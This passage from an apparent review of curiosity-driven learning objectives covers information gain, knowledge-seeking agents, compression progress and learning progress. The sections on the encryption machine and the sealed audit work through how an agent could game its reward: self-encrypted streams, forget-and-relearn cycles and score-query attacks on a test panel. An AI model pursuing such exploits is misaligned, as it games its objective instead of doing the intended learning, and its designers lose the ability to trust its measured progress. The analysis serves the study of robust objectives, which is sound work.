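The first term is the total uncertainty about what the experiment will show, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew θ. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) credits this form to Neil Houlsby and colleagues, who proposed it in 2011. Watching a dot that is randomly black or white scores zero because both terms equal 1 bit. For a test that is right 90% of the time about a fifty-fifty hypothesis, the terms are 1 and 0.47 bits, so the test scores 0.53 bits.

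Seeking surprise is a sound policy when every candidate experiment has the same amount of noise, because the second term of the formula is then constant and the best experiment is the one with the least predictable outcome. Loredo calls this maximum entropy sampling and applies it to simulated measurements of a planet orbiting another star. The astronomer should observe when predictions of the star's motion disagree most. Agents rewarded for prediction error do well in games with little randomness for much the same reason.

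However, the agent computes both terms from its own model, so EIG ignores noise only if the model correctly identifies what is random. Suppose the agent assumes that random dots on a screen follow some fixed sequence, and its hypotheses are all the possible sequences. Each hypothesis then predicts the next dot with certainty, so the second term is zero and every new dot is worth a full bit. The agent will watch the screen for as long as it has sequences left to rule out. Conversely, an agent whose model treats the digits of π as random will find the two terms equal and see no reason to study the digits.

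Every real model is wrong in some respect. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) stress that an experimenter who maximises EIG relies on the model twice, once to choose the experiment and again to interpret the result. They show the danger of a wrong model with an algorithm that searches for two hidden objects emitting a signal, choosing where to take each of 30 readings. With a correct model, the readings soon cluster around both objects. When some readings are corrupted in a way the model doesn't allow for, the algorithm misjudges which areas still need exploring and fails to locate the objects.

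Their remedy gives less weight to readings that look like outliers, both when updating beliefs and when predicting how informative an experiment will be. This helped most when outliers were common. In a study of drug concentrations over time where outliers were very likely, it beat ordinary EIG, but it did worse when the model was correct because it learned too slowly from good data. The user also has to choose how strongly to discount suspect readings before there is any data to base that choice on.

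Abdulsamad and colleagues treat the problem as a game. The experimenter picks an experiment, and an imaginary opponent then changes how the world produces data, within a fixed distance of the assumed model, to minimize what the experimenter learns. The experimenter chooses the experiment that yields the most information in this worst case. A number α between 0 and 1 represents trust in the model. At 1 the method reduces to ordinary EIG, while near 0 no experiment seems worth running. The experimenter also raises the probability of each observation to the power α when updating beliefs, so a lower α gives each observation less influence.

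They tested the method on a simulated A/B test, in which a website, for example, shows visitors two versions of a page and estimates the success rate of each. The true rates fluctuated more than the model assumed. Splitting visitors according to ordinary EIG gave a typical error of 0.106, hardly better than the 0.109 from random splits. Trusting the model less reduced the error to 0.071 at the best of the five settings tried. In a second problem, fitting a straight line to data with more extreme readings than expected, ordinary EIG did far better than random choices, and the robust version reduced the error by only about 4%. Abdulsamad and colleagues describe α as a subjective choice. They could identify the best setting afterwards because they knew the true process, but an experimenter who does not know it cannot.

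The A/B test also shows that such a method targets only the unknowns it is given. In a comparison with 100 visitors, the design with the lowest average error put all 100 in one group. The unknowns were the two success rates, and the objective did not require the experiment to compare the versions. Rainforth and colleagues accept that some dependence on a model is unavoidable when choosing data that nobody has collected yet. They say that simple rules of thumb can work better than EIG when no accurate model is available.

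### Knowledge-seeking agents

A more radical alternative to choosing a model is to include every model. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI considers all environments that a computer program could produce and plans to collect as much reward as possible across them. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) replaced the reward with knowledge, aiming for a completely autonomous agent that needs no teacher and explores its world as well as possible.

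The agent holds a set of hypotheses ν about its environment, each with a weight w that expresses its current belief. It predicts the next observation e with the weighted average

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e).

Orseau's early versions reward the agent for observations that this average makes improbable. One of these, Shannon-KSA, earns −log ξ(e), the surprisal from the previous section. This works in a deterministic world, because an observation there can only be uncertain if the agent doesn't yet know which hypothesis is true. In a random world, the agent is drawn to the noisy TV, as Orseau acknowledged in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*.

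Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, corrected this by rewarding the agent for the drop in the entropy of its weights:

reward = H(w before the observation) − H(w after it).

The resulting agent, KL-KSA, plans its actions to maximise expected information gain about which environment it is in. Orseau and colleagues prove that it doesn't count noise as information, that it avoids traps it could never escape, and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. The last property is rare. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that an ordinary Bayesian agent with the same prior learns how well its own policy does, but generally not what would have happened if it had acted differently.

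These proofs rest on strong assumptions. The true environment must be among the hypotheses, which rules out the kind of model error that made the search for hidden objects fail. In the version of most interest, the hypotheses are all computable environments, including random ones, and each starts with a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. That length depends on the programming language, so a person's choice of language still affects the weights. No computer can run the agent exactly. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* shows that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on a nearly optimal action, but it can't determine when the guesses have settled.

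Orseau also told Muehlhauser that an agent cannot fake knowledge, unlike reward, by manipulating the environment, since it already knows whatever it puts there. This bears on the worry about self-generated puzzles. KL-KSA gains nothing from throwing a die, one of Belikov's examples, once it knows the die is fair, because further throws give it no information about which environment it is in. If it starts with 1,024 equally likely environments, it can expect to gain at most 10 bits over its lifetime, however many puzzles it makes.

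The agent gives trivial facts the same credit, bit for bit, as a law of nature. Two environments that differ only in the contents of an arbitrary table are still different environments, so reading the table counts as gaining knowledge. The agent's preference for short programs affects which hypotheses it believes at first, but not how useful the answers are.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested small versions of these agents in mazes, mostly on a 10 × 10 grid. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward with probability 3/4. Other agents tried to collect the rewards, but the knowledge seekers did not value the rewards themselves. When the dispenser's location was the only unknown, the surprise seekers found it and stayed, because its rewards were the only randomness left in the maze. Once KL-KSA knew the location, it had nothing more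 to learn and moved at random.

The researchers then gave the agents a different model, in which the type of each tile was a separate unknown. With this model, KL-KSA explored much more than the surprise seekers. In one run it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had seen over 90% of the maze by step 440. It was also still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because the model kept refining a separate estimate for each one. The reward formula was the same as before, and the change in behaviour came from the unknowns the researchers had chosen.

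## Compression progress

In Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress, an agent earns reward whenever it finds a shorter way to write down the record of everything it has observed. Unlike expected information gain, this reward doesn't require somebody to list the unknowns.

### From a stored history to a reward

Schmidhuber describes four steps. The agent stores every action and observation. He considers this realistic because he estimates that half of a human brain's capacity could hold about 100,000 bits for every second of a lifetime. A learning algorithm then searches the record for regularities and keeps improving the program that compresses it. Each improvement earns a reward proportional to the number of bits it saves. Finally, a reinforcement learner uses these rewards to choose actions, so the agent seeks observations likely to bring further savings.

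As a formula, let C(p, h) be the number of bits it takes to state the compressor p and, with its help, the history h. If learning turns p into p′, the agent earns

r = C(p, h) − C(p′, h).

Both terms use the same history, including the newest observation, so a longer history does not lower the agent's reward. The reward increases when the description of that history gets shorter.

Schmidhuber defines how interesting some data D are in the same way. Let B be the simplicity of the data for a particular observer, measured as minus the number of bits that observer needs for them at time t. Interestingness is the rate at which simplicity rises:

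I(D, t) = ∂B(D, t) / ∂t.

He also calls B the observer's sense of beauty. A beautiful thing stops being interesting once the observer has learned everything that makes it simple.

Schmidhuber's main example is physics. Newton's law of gravity shortens the record of falling apples, but some of its predictions are slightly wrong, and correcting each error takes extra bits. Einstein's general relativity explains many of those errors compactly, so it compressed the data further. Schmidhuber uses the word "discovery" only for an unusually large improvement in compression.

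Darkness and white noise both bore such an agent because the number of bits in its record stops falling, so the reward is zero. The record of a dark room soon compresses to almost nothing, while the record of white noise stays long. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) adds an example with coloured boxes. Each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next red box, so it can predict where it will make progress without having seen what is inside.

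The scheme also handles the arbitrary table from the four-activity example better. Memorising a table that the agent has seen once saves no bits, because the contents move from the data into the compressor, and C counts both. Memorising saves bits only if the agent meets the table repeatedly. If the agent has met each of 100 yes-or-no entries ten times, storing the table once replaces 1,000 bits with 100. Further repetitions then bring no reward.

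### Working versions and uncomputable ideals

Nobody has built the full scheme. Re-encoding the whole history takes longer as the history grows, so an agent that acts in real time can't do it after every step. Schmidhuber suggests leaving some of this work for occasional "sleep" phases. The systems he reviews, built between 1990 and 2002, used only parts of the history and approximated compression progress.

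In one of the 1991 systems, a second network learned to predict how much each update would change the first network's predictions. Noise changes predictions in random directions that cancel out over time, so the second network learned to predict no lasting change from it. A system developed from 1997 to 2002 had two modules that wrote small programs and bet on the results of running them. When the modules disagreed, the system ran the program and transferred reward from the loser to the winner. A module could therefore gain reward from a regularity that its opponent had not yet found. Running a program took time, so the system favoured regularities that could be found quickly.

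Measuring progress still takes too much computation in modern neural networks, because the agent has to retrain its world model repeatedly during each episode to see what an observation taught it. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) examines whether sequence models that learn from examples in their input, without changing their weights, can avoid this retraining. One can hide a single observation from such a model and measure how much worse it predicts everything that comes later. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, over long runs, this measure approaches the true information gain for a broad class of experiments whose results don't depend on the current state of the world. In general environments, where each action starts from the state the last one left behind, they prove that no reward built from a finite number of the model's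 predictions always equals the information gain. Schmidhuber's description-length reward can't in general be calculated from those predictions, because it requires an explicit update of the model's beliefs.

Other parts of the theory are uncomputable. The limit of compression is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the history, and no general method can find that program. An agent can discover a shorter description, but it can't generally prove that none exists, so it can't tell whether it has understood its data or is stuck. The reward is still computable, because it compares two compressors the agent has, but the best possible way of choosing actions to maximise it is not. Schmidhuber offers that method only as a reference point.

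Another problem is that the agent learns how many bits it has saved only after doing the work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past savings predict future ones. As computing time increases, the shortest available description of a piece of data shrinks in sudden drops. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider data drawn at random from two very general distributions, one favouring short strings and the other favouring strings that short programs can produce. For both, they prove that the chance of another drop falls exponentially as the gap since the last one grows. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter. All else being equal, the agent should therefore work on the data whose description shortened most recently.

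These proofs measure computing time on a scale that grows faster than any computable function, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also tested the idea on programs that computers can run. They ran every program up to a certain length in three simple programming systems, about 2.4 billion programs, for up to 100,000 steps each. Again, the longer it had been since the last drop, the less progress remained. But the outputs of very short programs may be a poor guide to scientific data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect a long history of discoveries to matter more in fields such as biology or climate, where finding one regularity tends to reveal new puzzles.

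### The encryption machine

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the goal to give an AI. The Alignment Forum entry *unforeseen maximum* reports that he expected it to motivate science and art. In the question period, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, suggested that the AI could earn far more reward by building a device that generates a secret key, uses it to encrypt a very regular stream of ones and zeros, and then reveals the key. The stream looks random until the key appears, after which it can be compressed to almost nothing. Yudkowsky retold the exchange in a 2016 talk. The text of the talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, argues that people trying to foresee the maximum of a formula tend to overlook options that seem ridiculous to them, while a machine searches those options too.

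Suppose the device produces 1,000,000 random-looking bits, the key has 128 bits, and the program that decrypts and regenerates the stream takes 2,000 bits. A physical law, by comparison, might take 500 bits to state and cut each of 10,000 instrument readings from 16 bits to 6.

| | Encrypted stream | Physical law |
|---|---|---|
| Bits before | 1,000,000 | 160,000 |
| Bits after | 128 + 2,000 = 2,128 | 60,000 + 500 = 60,500 |
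| Bits saved | 997,872 | 99,500 |

The reward for the device is about ten times the reward for the law, partly because the device's data set is larger. With 62,500 readings, which also make 1,000,000 bits, the law would save 624,500 bits, and the reward for the device would be only 1.6 times as large.

The bigger difference is that the agent can keep making progress with the device. Once the agent knows the law, new readings take 6 bits each from the start and bring no further progress. But the device can use a new key, and since the agent already has the decryption program, compressing the second million bits saves 999,872 bits. At the 100,000 bits per second that Schmidhuber estimates for human storage, the agent could repeat this about every ten seconds for as long as it lasts.

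The reward formula makes this possible because it ignores the growth of the history. Add up all the rewards over the agent's life, and apart from the length of the compressor it started with, the total is

(bits each observation took when it arrived, added up) − (bits the whole history takes at the end).

The most rewarding data therefore take many bits to encode when they arrive and few once the agent has learned to compress them. Measurements governed by natural laws fit this description moderately well, since part of each reading usually stays unpredictable. An encrypted stream with a short key fits it almost perfectly. It is the purest form of self-generated puzzle, because the solution shortens the agent's encoding by a million bits but is useless for anything except that stream.

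### Computation costs and limits on what the agent can build

In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) examines a similar objection, which he credits to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator turns a secret seed of n bits into 2ⁿ bits that look random, and the agent later gains access to the seed. Whether the agent gets a reward from this depends on how it counts computing time.

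If only a program's length counts and not its running time, learning the seed barely shortens the description. Without knowing the seed, the agent can write a short program that stores the beginning of the stream, tries every possible seed and keeps the one that fits. This program would take an absurdly long time to run, but in the example above it needs only about 2,000 bits plus roughly 128 bits of the stream, almost exactly the length of the description once the seed is known.

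Schmidhuber also gives a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so halving the running time lowers it by one bit. Trying all 2¹²⁸ keys then adds about 128 bits, and learning the key saves roughly that much instead of 997,872. Looks calculates an even smaller gain for his own stream, which grows only with the logarithm of n. The time needed to write out 2ⁿ bits adds about n bits even when the agent knows the seed, and trying every seed adds little more. The gain is much larger when the stream is not much longer than the key, because writing out the stream is then quick while the search still takes extremely long. If the key to the million-bit stream were 499,000 bits long, learning it would still save the agent about 499,000 bits, five times as much as the law in the table.

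Neither way of counting helps an agent that could never run the search. Until the key appears, that agent has no usable description of the stream shorter than the stream itself. Looks accepts that the theory is meant for agents with limited computing power.

Another possible defence is that the agent may be unable to build the device or profit from it. The key has to come from somewhere the agent can't see, because if the agent picks the key itself, the key is already in its stored history and a good enough compressor would decode the stream at once. The compressor must also be able to run a decryption program, which a network that only predicts the next screen of a video game could hardly learn to do. The objection therefore doesn't threaten the curious agents that researchers have built for games. But this protection comes from the agents' weakness and would disappear as they improved.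 *Unforeseen maximum* describes the general danger that a goal looks harmless during development because the AI has few options, then fails when it has more. Restricting what the agent can build may not be enough either, since encrypted files with passwords stored elsewhere are common on ordinary computers.

Looks would instead weight the data by importance, so that compressing the knowledge in books or images of human faces would earn a reward but compressing a pseudorandom stream would not. He admits that this is less elegant. The weighting would stop the device, but only because somebody has decided beforehand which data matter, and a drive without human goals was supposed to avoid that decision.

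### Progress on a sealed audit

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, keep the reward for improvement but change the data that measure it. ("Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it.) Before training, the designer fixes a test distribution that the agent can't choose, alter or inspect, except through the scores it receives. The agent may still train on whatever it likes. If E(θ) is the model's average prediction loss on this sealed audit, the reward for step t is

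r(t) = E(θ(t−1)) − E(θ(t)).

The reward is signed, so the agent loses reward when its model gets worse. The proof that it can't inflate the total takes two lines:

Σ r(t) = [E(θ(0)) − E(θ(1))] + [E(θ(1)) − E(θ(2))] + … + [E(θ(T−1)) − E(θ(T))]

= E(θ(0)) − E(θ(T)).

Every loss except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes, and the agent's lifetime reward equals its net improvement on the audit, whatever it did in between. The total for Schmidhuber's reward had an extra term for the bits needed to encode new data when they arrive, and the encryption machine exploits that term. Here the test data never grow, so this term is absent. Learning the key to a stream outside the audit leaves the loss unchanged and earns no reward.

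The agent can't keep getting reward from noise inside the audit either, because with logarithmic loss no model can do better on average than the entropy of the source. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 1.2 bits per dot on a screen of random black and white dots. Learning that the dots are evenly split can reduce the loss to 1 bit, so the screen can yield at most 0.2 bits of progress per dot over the agent's whole life.

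In practice the audit uses a finite panel of examples, so its score may differ from the loss on the full distribution. Let Δ be the largest such difference for any model the agent could reach. The intermediate losses cancel when the rewards are summed, so the total reward exceeds the real improvement by at most 2Δ, however long the agent trains. Mittal and Gupta give a standard bound on Δ for a finite number of possible models. With 1,000 models, 512 examples and losses capped at 4.6, 2Δ is at most about 0.94 with 95% probability. This bound is loose. In their tests, the measured differences shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the panel size, as theory predicts. If the model is a large neural network that can memorise the panel, Δ may be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

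Mittal and Gupta show that each condition of the theorem matters by violating them one at a time. If the designer clips the reward, replacing negative values with zero, an agent can forget something, learn it again and collect the same reward on every cycle. In their test, clipped rewards added up to 1.42 even though the model had become slightly worse, by 0.07.

Scoring progress on the agent's own training stream means there is no fixed standard for measuring it. Progress was 29 to 30 units when measured on the stream but only 0.72 to 0.74 on the sealed audit, so the stream score overstated it by a factor of about 40. When the researchers biased the stream as far as the test allowed, progress on the audit turned slightly negative. Schmidhuber's score on the whole history has the same weakness, because the agent's actions determine what enters the history.

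Reusing a small panel can also inflate apparent progress. A model trained directly on a panel of 24 examples appeared to improve by 2.39 but got worse by 1.50 on new ones. In another test, an attacker that saw only the scores, not the examples, made 8,000 queries to a panel of 200 and pushed the apparent progress 3.24 above the real progress, well past the permitted 2Δ of 1.64. Rounding the scores before releasing them stopped the attack, as did making the panel much larger.

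Mittal and Gupta also compared different rewards for choosing what a model should practise. The model could train on 24 families of grid puzzles with learnable rules or on 8 families of pure noise. Except in the uniform and noise-free comparisons, the same algorithm allocated the training and only the reward changed. Accuracy is the share of relevant grid cells the model filled in correctly on the sealed audit.

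| What guided the training | Share spent on noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Signed progress on the audit | 0.219 | 0.387 |
| Prediction error | 0.504 | 0.338 |
| Random network distillation | 0.251 | 0.371 |
| Curiosity with inverse-model features | 0.179 | 0.347 |
| Nothing (all families equally) | 0.250 | 0.376 |
| Advance knowledge of which families are noise | 0.000 | 0.391 |

Rewarding prediction error directed half the training to noise, more than twice the share under the audit reward. The audit reward looks less impressive beside uniform training, which devotes 0.250 of its training to noise because a quarter of the families are noise. Curiosity with inverse-model features avoided noise better than the audit reward but produced a much less accurate model, so avoiding noise isn't enough to learn well. Even perfect knowledge of the noise improved accuracy over uniform training by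 only 0.015, and the audit reward achieved about three quarters of that gain. Mittal and Gupta call their lead in accuracy narrow.

### Choosing the audit

The theorem holds for any fixed audit, including a useless one. If the audit consists of questions about an arbitrary table, the agent will make provable progress on the table. If it contains only falling apples, moving from Newton's theory to Einstein's will count as almost no progress, because the two give nearly identical predictions for apples. Mittal and Gupta also say in their ethics statement that the result doesn't guarantee that the audit covers everything its users care about. In their experiment, puzzle generators written by other researchers determined what counted as progress.

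Someone therefore has to choose the audit, and that choice determines what is worth predicting. Even if the audit is a random sample of everything a set of sensors could record, a person still has to decide which sensors to use, where to put them and how to draw the sample. Such a sample also gives more weight to whatever the sensors record most often, so an hour of blank sky may count for more than a rare event that contradicts a theory. If the agent draws the sample itself, its score again measures progress on its own data stream.

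A fixed audit also limits curiosity, because the total reward can't exceed the starting loss minus the lowest achievable loss. Once an agent has learned all it can about the audit, it has no further reason to explore. Schmidhuber's growing history avoids this limit, but the encryption-machine exploit depends on that growth. To keep a sealed-audit agent exploring, somebody has to add new material to the audit, which means deciding again what the agent should learn to predict.

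## Learning progress as a way to choose tasks

A sealed audit gives an agent one score for everything it has learned. To decide what to practise next, the agent also needs to know which activities it is getting better at. Learning progress is the rate at which error falls or competence rises, measured separately for each activity. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner used it to control a robot in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007) and called their method Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity.

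Oudeyer and colleagues wanted a robot to develop as an infant does, moving from easy skills to harder ones without anyone designing the sequence. Rewarding prediction error would not achieve this, since a robot might keep running into a wall just because it can't predict the bounce. Some earlier researchers had instead compared a robot's recent error with its error a little before, whatever it had been doing at the time. That comparison is misleading once the robot has more than one activity. In the four-activity example, an agent that switches from white noise to the mastered task sees its error fall from 0.50 to 0.02. This drop is larger than any the agent could get by studying, even though it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues expected a robot rewarded for such drops to seek sudden switches between activities instead of practising any of them.

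### Progress region by region

Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity compares errors only between similar situations, and it learns from experience which situations are similar. The robot stores each experience as a list of numbers that records its sensor readings, its action, and the sensor readings that followed. At first, all experiences belong to one region. When a region holds more than 250 experiences, the program splits it in two at a value of one of the numbers, such as a particular wheel speed. It chooses the split that makes the outcomes within each part as alike as possible.

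Each region has its own predictor, which learns only from experiences in that region, and its own list of past errors. The learning progress in a region is

LP = (mean error 15 predictions ago) − (mean error now),

where each mean covers about 25 predictions. The averaging keeps one lucky prediction from looking like progress. Because the list contains only predictions from that region, the robot can leave an activity, do something else, and pick up the comparison when it returns. To choose an action, the robot draws up some candidates, finds the region each one falls into, and takes the candidate whose region has recently made the most progress. Sometimes it acts at random, which lets it discover progress elsewhere.

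The first test used a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. The robot set the speed of each wheel and the pitch of a sound, then predicted how far away the toy would be. One range of pitches made the toy move randomly. Another made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. A third made it stand still, so the distance depended on the wheels. The robot tried every kind of action for about the first 250 actions, then concentrated on the pitches that made the toy jump. Once it could predict those, it moved on to the pitches that made the toy stand still, and it rarely chose the random range. The program did not mark pitch as more important than wheel speed, but it first divided the robot's actions by pitch.

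Over 100 simulations, the robot learned the effect of its wheels about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random. In a typical run, though, the random robot was ahead for about the first 3,000 steps, because the curious robot was still concentrating on the easy pitches.

### The playground experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues then put a real robot, Sony's AIBO, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot could turn its head, crouch and bite, or bash with a leg. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether an object was in view, in its mouth, or swinging in front of it. The robot had no information about which actions worked on which toy.

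In the run described most fully, the robot began with random actions. It then stopped biting and bashing and only turned its head. Next it bit in all directions, bashed in all directions, and went back to moving its head, this time around one of the toys. It then spent a period biting the right toy, often successfully, and finally learned to bash the other one.

An experiment with the real robot took nearly a day, so the researchers recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a model of the playground on them, and ran 200 simulated experiments. In 34% of these, looking came first, aimless biting came before aimed biting, and aimless bashing came before aimed bashing. Every simulated robot went through a period of frequent successful biting, and 78% went through one of frequent successful bashing, although neither earned a reward in itself.

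People still shaped what the robot could discover. They stuck visual tags on the toys so that it could detect them, and gave it biting and bashing as ready-made movements. The usual order also follows the number of settings the robot had to control: two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing. Movements with fewer settings are probably quicker to learn, so the order depended partly on how the designers had divided up the robot's abilities.

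### When a skill gets worse

Learning progress as defined above is negative when a robot loses a skill, so the robot avoids the activity that most needs practice. Later versions use the absolute value of learning progress. In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) applied this measure to a simulated robotic arm that set its own goals. Each goal was to move the gripper to a chosen point, push a cube, lift a cube to a chosen place, or stack one cube on another.

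The arm's progress concerned competence instead of prediction. It spent a tenth of its episodes testing itself, and progress on a type of goal was the success rate in the latest batch of tests minus the rate in the batch before. With N types of goal, the arm chose type i with probability

p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) |LP(i)| / Σ |LP|,

where ε is the share of choices it makes at random. Suppose success at pushing has risen by 0.10, success at lifting has fallen by 0.30, and the other two types have not changed. With ε at 0.2, the arm practises lifting 65% of the time, pushing 25%, and the others 5% each.

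The arm learned to reach first, then to push, lift and stack. When its success at lifting dropped partway through one run, it returned to lifting. In a controlled test, the researchers shifted the arm's perception of a cube it had already learned to push. The arm regained 95% of its earlier performance after 43,000 episodes, while a version that chose goal types at random needed 78,000. Its advantage over the random version also grew as the researchers added more goals involving out-of-reach cubes. But the arm set its own goals only in a limited sense, since Colas and colleagues had defined the goal types and the range of goals within each.

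Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that people behave similarly. They cite an experiment in which the share of exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within a few trials of an unannounced change in the task. They also note that learning progress has no standard formula. Researchers have measured it as the change in prediction error, percentage of correct answers, competence or model precision.

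Ignoring the sign of learning progress makes random tasks more attractive. Suppose an agent guesses coin flips and compares its success rates in two batches of 15 guesses. The difference is zero on average, but its absolute value averages about 0.15, because luck in either direction now counts as progress. That is three times the agent's real gain of 0.05 on the physical law in the four-activity example. Batches of 1,500 guesses would reduce this average to about 0.015, but the agent would be slow to notice real changes. The arm that Colas and colleagues trained showed a mild form of this delay when it kept practising some skills after mastering them.

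### The table and the law

With accurate measurements, learning progress correctly scores white noise and the mastered task at zero, because the agent's error on them doesn't change. But the arbitrary table scores 0.20 and the physical law only 0.05. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity would choose the table every time, apart from its random actions, and an agent that chose in proportion to progress would spend 80% of its time on the table. Measuring relative progress would still favor the table, because the agent has halved its error on the table and reduced its error on the law by only a ninth.

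A single table causes little trouble. If the agent's error on it keeps halving, its progress falls from 0.20 to 0.10, 0.05 and then 0.025. If the law still yields progress of 0.05 per period, the law is then the better choice. The problem is greater when there are many tables, or when the agent invents its own tasks, as some theorem-proving systems do. Unlike compression progress, learning progress does not include the storage needed for what the agent memorises.

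### What people choose to practise

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested whether people use a similar signal. They analysed the choices of 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned the answer. In three of the families, visible features such as the size of a flame determined which food a monster liked. In the fourth, the preferred food was random each time, so there was nothing to learn.

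After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 free choices. The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other group could play however they liked. The table shows how each group divided its free choices.

| Family | Free to choose | Told to learn |
|---|---|---|
| One feature varies and decides the food | 33.0% | 20.6% |
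| Two features vary, one decides | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Two features vary, both decide | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Random | 23.4% | 36.9% |

The people with a goal spent the most time on noise. They tended to pick whichever family they were getting wrong, which is sensible if every family is learnable. They still finished slightly ahead, answering 79% correctly across the families, compared with 76% for the free group.

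Ten and colleagues then fitted a formula to each player's choices, in which the appeal of a family was

w₁ × (recent share of correct answers) + w₂ × (recent learning progress).

The weights w₁ and w₂ differed from person to person. For more than 70% of players in each group, this formula explained their choices better than one with either term alone. Players who mainly followed progress were less drawn to the random family than those who mainly sought low scores. Of the progress followers, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who sought low scores. The players were not randomly assigned to these strategies, so other differences between them may account for some of that gap.

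Young children show a similar preference. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found that 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game about finding hidden characters tended to choose activities that were newer to them and offered more progress. Both experiments concern how people avoid wasting effort on tasks they can't learn or already know. The monster game could not test whether learning progress leads people to important questions, because no imaginary monster's food preferences matter more than another's.

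### An environment full of dull tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the problem of triviality in OMNI. They took 15 tasks from Crafter that they considered interesting, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, and added 90 dull ones, mostly repeats with different quantities. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. One agent chose tasks at random, another chose them by absolute learning progress, and a third did the same after the language model GPT-3 had filtered out the dull tasks. They trained each agent for 100 million steps and repeated the experiment ten times. In the table, a task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time.

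| How the agent chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | All learnable tasks learned, of 105 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 0.52 |
| Learning progress with filter | 14 | 82 | 0.78 |

Choosing tasks by learning progress alone worked far better than choosing at random, because the agent ignored the impossible tasks. But it also practised the dull ones, and learned about five fewer interesting tasks than the agent with the filter. The agent with the filter learned more of the dull tasks as well, although it hardly practised them. Collecting several pieces of wood uses the same skill as collecting one, so much of what the agent learned from the interesting tasks probably carried over to the dull ones.

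The experiment tells us less about whether GPT-3 can recognise importance. The researchers decided which tasks were dull, gave the model examples of how to choose, and told it that the aim was to learn as many "interestingly different" skills as possible. A perfect filter based on their own division did hardly better than GPT-3, which had therefore reproduced a distinction that people had already drawn. GPT-3 also handled two other kinds of dull task, combinations of interesting tasks and tasks that differed only in wording.

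In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, an agent trained on tasks proposed by GPT-4 learned 13 tasks, while an agent that used learning progress to choose among randomly generated tasks learned 2. Most of the random tasks were too difficult, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from GPT-4 proposing interesting tasks and how much from it proposing feasible ones.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), the successor to OMNI, also removes the fixed environment. A language model reads a sample of earlier successes and failures from an archive, describes a new task, and writes the program that simulates the task and calculates the reward, for example for crossing a bridge with moving segments. The system then compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new, much as a researcher checks the literature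 before publishing. If the task passes, a simulated robot trains on it and the result goes into the archive. The system uses this record to judge what is learnable, instead of calculating learning progress for every possible task. Other systems that invent environments, such as POET, rely on the agent's current level of success.

Both systems assume that language models have absorbed people's sense of what is interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) notes that nobody had tested this by directly comparing the goals that models and people choose. In its simple learning task, they chose differently. Zhang and colleagues expect another problem if a program learns to produce tasks that the filter approves of, because approval may then no longer be a good sign that a task is interesting. They suggest regularly correcting the filter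 with human ratings, which would make people's judgement a permanent part of the method.

### Predicting progress on thousands of goals

An agent with thousands of goals can't try each one often enough to measure its progress, so developers have usually sorted the goals into groups by hand. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) replaces the groups with a small language model. One copy of the model acts, and another predicts the chance of success at any goal from the goal's description. Learning progress is the absolute difference between the current prediction and that of an earlier saved version. Since the model comes to represent similar goals in similar ways, a success at growing one plant also raises its predictions for other plants.

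MAGELLAN was tested in a text world where the agent picks up objects and grows plants and animals. Of 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible in ways that were not obvious. Growing a lion, for example, fails if the scene contains no water, because the agent needs water to get plants. Only about 25 of the possible goals involved growing a carnivore. MAGELLAN was the only method without hand-made groups of goals to reach 90% success in every category. On goals the agent had never practised, its predictions missed the true success rate by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately.

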